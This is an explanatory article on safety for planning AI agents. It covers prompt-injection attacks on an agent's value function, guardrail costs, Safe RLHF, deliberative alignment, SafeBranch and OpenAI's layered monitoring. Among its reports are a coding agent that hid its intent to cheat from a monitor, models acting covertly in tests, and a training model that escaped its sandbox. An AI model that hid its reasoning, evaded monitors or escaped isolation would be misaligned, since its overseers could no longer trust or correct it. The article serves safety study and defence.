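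| Model | Unsafe behaviour in tool tasks, without → with LCO | Runs in which tweets grew more toxic, without → with LCO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31.7% → 7.0% | 54.5% → 46.2% |
| GPT-4 | 22.2% → 7.0% | 76.0% → 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21.5% → 4.2% | 68.8% → 42.9% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 33.1% → 6.3% | 85.0% → 52.6% |

Random fluctuation alone would make toxicity rise in about half of the runs, so most of the LCO figures in the last column show little or no upward trend. The size of the improvement in tool tasks is less certain, because in a separate test of LCO's components its rate of unsafe behaviour is 2.1% with GPT-3.5 and 0.7% with GPT-4, instead of 7.0% with both.

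Simpler defences sometimes performed as well as LCO. Goal Priority, a prompt that puts safety ahead of the task, matched LCO's 7.0% unsafe rate with GPT-3.5 and scored higher for helpfulness. It also had lower toxicity than LCO with GPT-3.5 and Qwen. LCO's advantage was clearer in tool tasks with the other three models, where Goal Priority's unsafe rate was between 14.6% and 17.4%.

The component test also suggests that search needs written constraints. On tweets with GPT-4, the constraints alone lowered the share of runs with rising toxicity to 41.7%, while search alone left it at 60.5%.

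More candidates made the agent safer in this case. On the tool tasks, the rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 18.8% without LCO to 8.6% with one initial candidate and 4.4% with three. Five candidates brought almost no further improvement and used nearly seven times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. This is consistent with the earlier example, because LCO ranks candidates partly by safety instead of by task score alone.

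However, the experiment could miss some selection on error. GPT-4o chose the actions, and GPT-4, an earlier model from the same company, classified behaviour as safe or unsafe. If both models failed to recognise the same kinds of unsafe action, the search could favour those actions while the measured rate of unsafe behaviour still fell. GPT-4o's ratings agreed with human ratings 92.5% of the time, but agreement on ordinary actions doesn't guarantee agreement on the ones a search selects. All the agent models are also several generations old.

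### When someone manipulates what the evaluator sees

Those experiments did not include deliberate attempts to fool the evaluator. On the open web, a seller or a forum user might try to fool it, and the value function receives the same pages as the proposer.

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* tests this on the tree-search planner from the 2024 proposal. Koh, who led the work on that planner, is also a co-author of this paper. The researchers wrote 200 tasks for the imitation websites in VisualWebArena. In each task, a user makes an ordinary request, while an attacker on the site wants the agent to do something else, such as put a particular product in the cart or report a false price. The attacker can change only their own content, not the rest of the site, the user's request or the agent's prompts.

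The planner ran on GPT-4o and considered three actions at a time, looking one step ahead. The researchers varied which component received the manipulated content. They also tested an agent without a search tree, in which an evaluator judges a complete attempt and, if it rejects it, writes feedback for a second one. The attacker's success rates were:

| Manipulated content reaches | Tree search with a value function | Second attempt after an evaluator's feedback |
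|---|---|---|
| The proposer, with no evaluator present | 31% | 31% |
| The proposer only | 26% | 25% |
| The proposer and the evaluator | 38% | 36% |
| The evaluator only | 8% | 8% |

A value function blocks some attacks if the manipulated content doesn't reach it. If the content does reach it, the value function tends to give high scores to actions that serve the attacker, and the agent becomes easier to attack than it would be with no value function. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, because on 200 tasks the drop in attack success from 31% to 26% is only ten tasks and the rise from 31% to 38% is 14. The pattern is more credible because it appears in both kinds of agent.

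The 8% in the last row comes from search itself. The proposer saw only genuine content and would rarely have put the attacker's action first. But the planner also explored less likely suggestions, and the manipulated value function could promote one of them. The researchers conclude that "the more the agent explores, the more it can be exploited". They tested this with a very small search tree, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the risk grows in a larger one.

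The rates also cover only what happens once an agent meets an attack, so they don't predict how often an agent would go wrong in ordinary use. The researchers chose tasks that an agent could complete without interference, and started each run on the page with the manipulated content.

Telling the model to ignore suspicious instructions didn't help, even when the prompt told it to stop as soon as it noticed one. Having another model paraphrase the page's text lowered the attack's success rate only from 31% to 27.5%. A more thorough check, which examined each image separately and compared it with the text, brought the rate close to zero, but it took a lot of computation because 70% of the pages had more than ten images. An attacker could also target this check, and the researchers calculate that such an attack could succeed up to 38% of the time.

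The results depend heavily on the model, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Under the same conditions, the older GPT-4V followed the attacker 67% of the time, compared with 31% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's newer reviewer for Codex did much better against synthetic prompt injections, but that test used a different kind of agent and no tree search.

Adding a safety rule to the value function wouldn't remove this weakness, because the model that applies the rule would read the same page. Manipulated content can also make selection on error worse. For example, it might raise the share of drafts that are unsafe from 10% to 30%, and the share of unsafe drafts that pass the check from 5% to 50%. With five candidates, the chance that at least one unsafe draft passes would then rise from 2.5% to 56%.

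The 26% result suggests that keeping the evaluator away from content outsiders control would be a partial remedy. A separate model could judge only the user's request and the proposed action, but it would know less about the page and might misjudge some harmless actions. Checks based on data labels avoid this problem because they don't rely on a model's reading of the page.

### LeCun's guardrails

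The computer scientist Yann LeCun goes further than the 2024 proposal. He wants to build safety into the objective of every plan and argues that an agent built this way could not break its rules.

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, describes a planner that uses a world model to predict the result of each possible sequence of actions. A task cost measures how far the result is from the goal, and "guardrail" costs measure danger. The planner looks for the sequence with the lowest total:

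minimise C_task(s_T) + Σ_t C_guard(s_t), where s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)

Here f is the world model, a_t is the action at step t, and s_t is the predicted state. The guardrail costs apply to every predicted state, not only the final one, s_T. They are fixed, so the agent can't learn to ignore them. When results are uncertain, the planner can plan for the average case or the worst case. In a plan with several levels, such as a trip broken down into a taxi ride and a flight, guardrails apply at each level.

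LeCun made the strongest version of the claim in an interview, as reported in *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM：無法通往AGI* by the Taiwanese news outlet 鉅亨網. He said that such a system would first rule out every sequence that breaks a safety constraint and then choose the one closest to the goal, so it would be unable to violate the constraints by design. He contrasted this with training methods, which in his view only make dangerous outputs less likely.

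The formula penalizes violations, while the interview describes a veto, and only a veto (or an infinite penalty) builds obedience into the design. Even then, the planner follows the guardrail as written, applied to the states the world model predicts. If the guardrail cost is zero for a draft with customer data in an image, the planner can send that draft without violating any of its constraints.

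According to 鉅亨網, LeCun acknowledged that a developer could design the cost badly and that the world model could predict wrongly, but he considers these failures easier to find and fix than a language model's. This is plausible if the guardrail is a short written rule that an engineer can read and test, but less convincing if it is a trained network, which may be as hard to inspect as a language model.

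His latest statement, at an event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, is more cautious. He said that future objective-driven systems could assess safety constraints before acting, whereas fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain a language model completely. According to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026), a Chinese report on the event, he admitted this would not be simple but called it a problem that engineering can solve. According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a Korean report, he also said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet.

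LeCun explains recent failures in a similar way. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he blames badly designed sandboxes for incidents such as the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and says, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." This supports his case for better engineering, but it also illustrates his critics' main concern, that an agent faithfully pursuing its objective can still do harm if the objective leaves something out.

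### Can anyone write the cost?

An earlier paper by LeCun proposes a fixed cost module with basic drives, such as avoiding damage and staying charged, and social ones, such as enjoying human company. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that LeCun's design leaves the hardest part unsolved, because nobody knows how to write a cost that would reliably make a highly capable agent care about people or stay under their control.

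Some of the drives could work against that aim. An agent with a drive to keep its battery charged has a reason to stop people from switching off its charger. Removing this drive wouldn't solve the problem, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference.

To build a social drive such as kindness, which a computer can't measure directly, a developer might ask people to label scenes by how happy the humans in them look, train a network on the labels, and freeze the network as part of the cost. The planner would then search for situations that the network scores well. These could include scenes of people whom the agent has drugged into praising it, or manipulated videos that the network wrongly scores as happy.

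The frozen network may misjudge situations unlike its training examples, and a second network, which predicts the future cost of a plan, may also make mistakes. A capable planner would tend to find both kinds of error because it looks for plans with unusually low estimated costs, and it selects from a far larger range of plans than an office assistant has.

The rule that a cost function enforces may change even if the function is frozen. If the function takes the world model's internal description of a situation as input, and the world model keeps learning, the same numbers could come to represent something else.

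*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* replies to Byrnes and suggests changes to H-JEPA, LeCun's architecture. In the surrounding discussion, one suggestion is to train separate networks that translate the world model's internal states into text people can read. Another is to let the world model change only slowly, so that human overseers and the rest of the system can keep up. These ideas address the shifting meaning of the model's internal states more directly than they address what the cost should contain.

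The objection applies to some of the office assistant's possible rules more than others. A company can forbid emails to anyone outside an approved list without a formula for human welfare. A penalty based on the results of leaks would be riskier. A planner penalised for privacy complaints from customers, for instance, could reduce complaints by hiding leaks from them.

### Whether to plan against an evaluator at all

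Some alignment researchers conclude that developers should avoid agents that search for the plan an evaluator rates highest. Such a design requires an evaluator that makes no serious mistake on any plan the search might reach, and the number of plans grows exponentially with their length. With five possible actions per step, there are 3,125 five-step plans but about 95 trillion 20-step plans. Nobody could test an evaluator on more than a tiny fraction of the longer plans.

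Others reply that developers will use planning because it works, and that no safer algorithm of similar power is available. If so, researchers have to find objectives that are safe to plan against, however difficult that is. Those who hold this view accept that avoiding such planners would be reasonable if planning proved to be of little use, or if everyone could be persuaded not to build them.

The two sides are closer than they first appear, because the critics accept planning. They object to an agent whose aim is to get a high rating, and would prefer one that has the intended goal itself and plans how to reach it. They have not offered a worked-out method for building such an agent.

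They also disagree about how much the danger depends on the agent's surroundings. If the evaluator is part of the outside world, such as a manager who approves emails, the agent could deceive or pressure that person. An evaluator that only scores plans inside the agent can't be influenced this way, so one side doubts that a wider range of possible actions increases the danger. The other side answers that a wider range contains more unusual plans, some of which will happen to score far too high.

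The developer of a web agent can reduce the problem without settling this debate. The planner can search fewer and shorter plans, choose the safest plan that is good enough instead of the one with the highest task score, and let ordinary software enforce simple rules. A program that compares a recipient with an approved list gives the same answer however many drafts the planner tries. Search still poses a risk for rules that need judgement, such as sharing only what the supplier needs.

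## Constraints applied in training compared with checks at inference time

Developers can also reduce violations before the planner starts searching by training the proposer to suggest fewer unsafe actions. If the office assistant's language model rarely attaches the customer file, fewer unsafe drafts reach the check, so it has fewer chances to miss one. Developers can penalise harmful outputs during reinforcement learning, teach the model to reason about written rules, or train it on pairs of safe and unsafe actions.

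### A cost model during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing a language model's answers. A reward model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and a training algorithm then changes the language model's weights so that its answers earn higher rewards. With only one reward, a very helpful answer can score well even if it is harmful. *Safe RLHF* (2023) therefore gives harm a score of its own:

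1. People compare pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm.
2. A reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model from the harm comparisons.
3. The language model answers a prompt, and both models score the finished answer. Every token before the last gets a reward and a cost of zero.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the reward minus λ times the cost. It also penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour.
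5. The algorithm updates λ, the Lagrange multiplier, and the process repeats from step 3.

This puts a limit on the average cost, as in a constrained Markov decision process. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also read images, gives the update in step 5 as

ln λ_{k+1} = ln λ_k + α λ_k J_C

where k counts the rounds, α sets the size of the step and J_C is positive when the average cost is over its limit. The logarithm keeps λ above zero and makes it change faster when it is already high. With α = 0.1 and J_C = 0.5, one update raises λ from 1 to about 1.05, but from 4 to about 4.89.

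After training, the developer can discard the cost model and λ because the finished model runs without them. The constraint remains only as a change in the weights.

The same objective also works at inference time, which allows a fairly direct comparison. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, start from the mathematical solution to the training problem. For a fixed λ, the best possible model gives each answer y to a prompt x the probability

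π_λ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp( (r − λc) / β )

Here π_ref is the original model, r the reward, c the cost and β the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Training is meant to reach these probabilities by changing the weights. The inference-time method leaves the weights unchanged, samples several answers from the original model and picks the one with the highest r − λc.

To choose λ, the researchers sample answers to a small set of calibration prompts and calculate the average cost under the formula. This cost never rises as λ increases, so a simple search finds the smallest λ that meets the limit. For a three-billion-parameter version of Llama, λ was 0.6. In tests, smaller values broke the limit, while larger ones made the answers less helpful than necessary.

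On 1,024 test prompts, Safe RLHF gave the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness. The inference-time method gave more helpful answers than SafeDPO, a simpler training method that learns from preference pairs, and was about as harmless. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers instead of specialised reward and cost models, Safe RLHF was still best, but changing λ made almost no difference to the inference-time method's results. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini treating helpfulness and harmlessness as nearly the same quality. That is plausible, but the evidence that a well-chosen λ helps still comes only from the specialised models. The experiments cover only small models and written answers, not actions.

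### Training a model to reason about written rules

A cost model tells the language model how harmful an answer was, but not which rule it broke. *Deliberative alignment*, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, trains on the rules themselves:

1. A model receives a request together with the relevant written rules and produces a chain of reasoning that applies them, followed by an answer.
2. A judge model, which also has the rules, selects the best examples.
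3. The developers delete the rules from the prompts and train the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the rules and apply them unprompted.
4. In a round of reinforcement learning, the judge rewards final answers that follow the rules. It doesn't see the reasoning behind them.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research tested whether this training reduces covert actions, such as secretly withholding information that matters to the task. In their test situations, it lowered the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also remarked more often that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself makes models less likely to act covertly, so the drop could be smaller in ordinary use.

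An office assistant with this training might reason that the supplier is an outsider, that the attachment contains customer data and that the rules forbid sending it. Such reasoning can handle cases nobody listed in advance. But it is still a model's output, so it can misstate a rule or leave out the attachment.

### SafeBranch: learning from the step that went wrong

Both methods above evaluate a finished answer. In a long task, a single step may cause the violation, and a score for the whole run doesn't identify that step. *SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) trains only on that step. Its agent is Qwen3-VL-32B, a vision-language model that controls a simulated household robot.

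1. The agent attempts tasks in a simulator. The benchmark supplies short logical statements that define the hazards, such as a tap left running. Software tests some of these statements before each action and the rest when the task is complete.
2. When the software detects a violation, GPT-4o acts as a critic. It writes a short piece of advice and, for hazards found at the end, identifies the responsible step.
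3. The simulator returns to that step, and the agent proposes another action with the advice in its prompt.
4. The researchers delete the advice. This leaves a *branch pair*: one situation with an unsafe action and a safe one.
5. A language model and then the researchers remove pairs in which the new action can't be executed, doesn't fix the hazard or makes sense only with the advice.

In one example, the agent has to clean a dusty electric fan with a wet paper towel. It first proposes wiping the running fan. After the critic's advice, it proposes turning the fan off. The agent then trains on both actions, using a prompt that doesn't mention safety.

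The software detected 853 violations in 608 attempts. After filtering, 633 pairs remained, of which 475 came from the training tasks. The agent first learns to imitate the safe actions and then trains on the pairs with the loss

L = −E[ log σ( β(r⁺ − r⁻) ) ], where r = log π(y|h) − log π_ref(y|h)

Here h is the situation, y is an action, r⁺ is the safe action, and r⁻ is the unsafe one. π is the model being trained, π_ref is a frozen copy, β is 0.1, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model makes the safe action more likely relative to the unsafe one.

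This is the standard *direct preference optimisation* loss, so the new part is the data. When trained with the same loss on pairs of whole runs, one safe and one unsafe, the agent completed none of the 32 test tasks safely. Whole runs differ at many steps, so the training signal doesn't identify which difference made one of them unsafe.

Deleting the advice from the training prompts was just as important. When it stayed in, agents completed 13.8% of tasks safely instead of 28.1%. One of these agents cited the advice as its reason for turning the fan off, although its prompt no longer contained any. Deliberative alignment removes the rules from its training prompts for the same purpose.

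### SafeBranch compared with a planner

Lee and colleagues compare SafeBranch with a one-step lookahead planner similar to the 2024 proposal. At each step, the untrained agent generates two actions. The planner tries each one in the simulator, gets a safety score between 0 and 1 from the same Qwen3-VL model, restores the simulator, and carries out the action with the higher score.

The table also includes a GPT-4o critic that supervises the untrained agent while it works. The second set of tasks adds an unrelated object to each scene, and the third replaces the object the task is about. Each cell shows the share of tasks completed, followed by the share completed safely.

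| Method | 32 test tasks | 147 tasks with an extra object | 138 tasks with a new target object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | 65.6% / 3.1% | 89.9% / 5.1% | 80.3% / 4.8% |
| One-step lookahead | 21.9% / 0% | 24.4% / 6.1% | 13.3% / 4.4% |
| SafeBranch | 59.4% / 28.1% | 81.9% / 35.5% | 69.4% / 46.9% |
| Untrained agent with GPT-4o critic | 65.6% / 40.6% | 76.2% / 52.4% | 72.3% / 61.6% |

SafeBranch completed far more tasks safely than the lookahead planner on all three sets, but its completion rate was somewhat lower than the untrained agent's.

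The planner uses compute on every action, while SafeBranch uses it before deployment. The planner took 24–30 seconds per decision, including about 10 seconds to generate the two candidates, and 10–12 minutes per task. SafeBranch needed 67.1 GPU-hours and 1,875 calls to GPT-4o, almost all of it to collect and filter the pairs. Training took only 2.9 GPU-hours. Once deployed, the agent needs no extra calls, whereas a critic that made one call per step would reach 1,875 calls after about 235 tasks.

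Using one model as both actor and scorer is fair in one respect, because neither method can call on a stronger model during the test. It shows that this model's own judgement, applied one step at a time, isn't enough to make it safe. As a test of safety values in general, though, the comparison favours SafeBranch in several ways:

- SafeBranch learned from GPT-4o's advice and from the benchmark's exact definitions of each hazard. The planner's scorer received only a prompt with a list of hazard types.
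- The scorer rated safety alone. With no task score, the planner had no reason to prefer an action that made progress, which probably explains much of the fall in completed tasks.
- The planner looked one step ahead, but 244 of the benchmark's 321 safety conditions apply only at the end of a task. An open cabinet is harmless if the robot closes it later, and a score for the next state can't show whether it will.
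- Both candidates came from the untrained agent, which completed only one of the 32 test tasks safely. If it suggested two unsafe actions, the planner had to choose one of them.

The GPT-4o critic, a stronger check, had more safe completions than SafeBranch in all three sets, but the comparison favours the critic. It used the benchmark's own hazard definitions while the agent worked, so in one set of 147 tasks none of its 56 warnings before an action was a false alarm. It could also return the simulator to an earlier step and let the agent try again. An office assistant doesn't have a perfect list of violations and can't recall an email after sending it.

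The exact percentages are also uncertain. On the 32 test tasks, the critic leads SafeBranch by 13 tasks to nine. The researchers trained each model once and used these same tasks to choose when to stop training. SafeBranch's safe completion rate depended heavily on that choice, falling from 28.1% at step 30 to 16.1% at step 50 and 3.4% at step 150. The two larger sets give stronger evidence, and the most relevant methods rank in the same order on both.

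### How the two approaches differ

| | Constraint in the proposer's weights | Check at inference time |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a rule | Usually requires new examples and more training | An operator can edit a written rule or threshold, but a learned safety value may need retraining |
| Cost per action | Little or none after training | Extra computation for each check, and more if the planner tries several actions |
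| Need for access to weights | Yes, to train the model | No for checks on actions, yes for probes that read the model's internal state |
| Who can remove it | Anyone who can retrain the model, while a user may get around it with a clever prompt | Anyone who controls the software around the model |
| Unfamiliar situations | The model may apply the rule sensibly, but gives no reliable sign when it doesn't | A written rule works if it covers the case, while a learned check may misjudge it |
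| What can be guaranteed | An estimated violation rate for situations like those in the tests | For an exact rule, that each approved action complies; for a learned check, at most a limit on its error rate |

Many companies rent a language model from a developer and can't change its weights, so inference-time checks are the only constraint they fully control. If the developer publishes the weights, others can run the model without the original checks, but removing a trained constraint takes at least some further training.

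Lee and colleagues also provide some evidence on unfamiliar situations. SafeBranch's gains held up with new objects, but those tasks kept the original safety rules, so they don't show how the agent would handle a new kind of rule. On a second benchmark, the researchers retrained the agent with a version of their method that produced no usable training pairs for two of the five hazard types. Accuracy on one of these, food spoilage, stayed at 7.9%, and accuracy on the other, falls and trips, rose only from 0% to 7.8%. Accuracy on property damage, which the training pairs covered, rose from 3.4% to 42.8%.

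### Rarer proposals, uncertified actions

Training changes the probability of an unsafe proposal. Suppose it cuts the share of the office assistant's drafts that are unsafe from 10% to 1%, while the check still wrongly passes 5% of unsafe drafts. When the planner searches over 100 drafts, the chance that at least one unsafe draft passes falls from 39% to about 5%, with no change to the planner or the check.

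This probability is little help in judging the particular draft the planner is considering. A draft that contains the customer file breaks the rule whether such drafts make up 10% of the total or 0.01%. Testing can't rule out leaks either. If the assistant completes 3,000 test actions without a leak, its true leak rate could still be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 10,000 actions would produce about ten leaks. The 0.1% limit also assumes that the tests resemble real use.

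A check at inference time examines each draft. If the rule is exact and the check has the facts it needs, it can certify that an email goes only to an approved recipient. But it can't improve the draft. Suppose the only acceptable email requires a step that the proposer suggests once in 1,000 samples. A planner that samples 20 times would see that step in about 2% of cases, and in the rest, the check would reject every draft. If training raised the rate to one in two, the planner would almost always have an acceptable option.

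The GPT-4o critic had this limit. It supervised 147 tasks with an extra object, and 46 runs failed on safety. In 34 of those, the critic correctly identified a missing final step, such as closing a cabinet, but the agent's new plan left it out again.

The two approaches therefore compensate for different weaknesses. InferenceGuard, which steers a model's answers with a safety budget, reached 100% safe answers only with the model that had already had safety training. The combination works best when the check can recognise the proposer's remaining mistakes. If training removes only the obvious violations, the check may catch a smaller share of what is left. In the example, if the check passed half of the remaining unsafe drafts instead of 5%, the risk per draft would be 1% × 50% = 0.5%, the same as before training.

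### When the check becomes a training signal

An operator who runs a check soon has many blocked drafts and can train the proposer on them. SafeBranch shows that this can work with violations that software detected. It is risky, though, because training rewards drafts for passing the check, and a draft can pass while breaking the rule.

Suppose 90% of the assistant's drafts are clean, 9% have the customer file attached and 1% contain the same data in an image. The check flags every attachment but can't read images. A clean draft earns a reward of 0.8, and any draft with customer data earns 0.9 because it saves the supplier a question. A flagged draft loses one point. The formula from Chittepu and colleagues then gives the ideal result of training, where a smaller β lets the model move further from its original behaviour:

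| | Clean drafts | File attached | Data in an image | Share flagged | Share that leaks data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 9% | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| Moderate training (β = 0.05) | 92.4% | about 0% | 7.6% | about 0% | 7.6% |
| Strong training (β = 0.025) | 62.2% | about 0% | 37.8% | about 0% | 37.8% |

After either kind of training, the check flags almost no violations. The true leak rate falls slightly with moderate training but nearly quadruples with strong training, and the check then misses every leak. If the operator had used the check only to filter the original proposer's drafts, about 1.1% of the approved drafts would have leaked data, before any selection by task score.

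This can happen without the proposer intending it, because training makes rewarded behaviour more common, and a draft that breaks the rule without triggering the check receives the same reward as one that the check approved correctly. Search also selects for the check's errors, but training stores the results in the weights, so they appear in every later task.

Experiments since 2025 have found this effect in models that reason in writing. OpenAI researchers trained a coding agent with a penalty whenever a monitor found an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the agent kept cheating but stopped stating the intention, which removed the evidence the monitor relied on. Weaker pressure improved the agent's behaviour. The outcome seems to depend on how strong the training pressure is and how easily the model can earn the reward in ways the monitor doesn't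 detect.

By 2026, this finding had influenced OpenAI's recommended practice. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company's September guidelines recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders used in training. Monitors can still read the reasoning, but the model gets no reward for making it look innocent. The guidelines do recommend penalising models that exploit flaws in their test environments and tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested. A month later, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) devoted a section to monitoring agents without encouraging them to hide or evade.

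An operator of the office assistant could follow the same principle by training on one check and keeping another, with different blind spots, out of training. The second check would then give a more reliable estimate of how often the assistant still breaks the rule. It can lose this independence if the operator keeps retraining until it detects no violations and discards every version that fails, because this selects for models that pass it.

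This risk is smaller with exact rules. If software compares each recipient with an approved list, a proposer can pass the check only by choosing an approved recipient. Training the proposer on the result of this check teaches it the rule as written, but not anything the rule leaves out.

### How developers combine the layers

Developers of the most capable models use training and checks together. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes four layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm. The layers include alignment, which here means training a model to act as intended, as well as monitoring and sandboxing. How much OpenAI relies on each depends on the stage:

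| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training | Sandboxes with no live internet access | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Use by OpenAI's employees | More of the internet, Slack, code and internal systems | Alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring |
| Public release | Users' own computers and data | Alignment and system-level controls |

During training, the developer doesn't yet know how well the model has learned its constraints, so safety has to depend mostly on outside controls. As the model gains access to real tools, a sandbox that blocked every harmful action would also block most of the useful ones, so safety depends more on the model's own behaviour. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

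Separate layers proved useful in September 2026. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November account, a model in training used a flaw in the network's configuration to get past its isolation and gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The control runs in the system that serves the models, so each research project doesn't have to build its own.

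Monitoring takes less computation than a full search but often acts later. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's monitoring system as of August. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the actions, the available reasoning and the sequence of events. This adds an estimated 20% to the computation being monitored. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. That may be soon enough to stop an intrusion that takes hours, but an office assistant's email would have reached the supplier long before then.

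OpenAI's Codex, a released product, uses both training and inference-time checks. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes a sandbox that normally lets the agent edit files in the user's project and read most other files, but blocks network access. Without a network, a command can't upload the user's passwords, even if the model tries. But the sandbox can't detect whether an edit it permits is harmful. For example, the agent could insert malicious code into a software package in the project, and the user's editor might later run that code outside the sandbox. OpenAI relies on training to make such an edit unlikely. Codex can also use its separate reviewer to check requests to leave the sandbox.

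The office assistant could divide its rules similarly. Software could block unapproved recipients and enforce the labels on customer data. Training could make the assistant less likely to include details the supplier doesn't need, and a separate model could review the remaining drafts. But if that model had also supplied the training signal, the assistant would have learned to write drafts it approves, so training and review could both fail on the same email.
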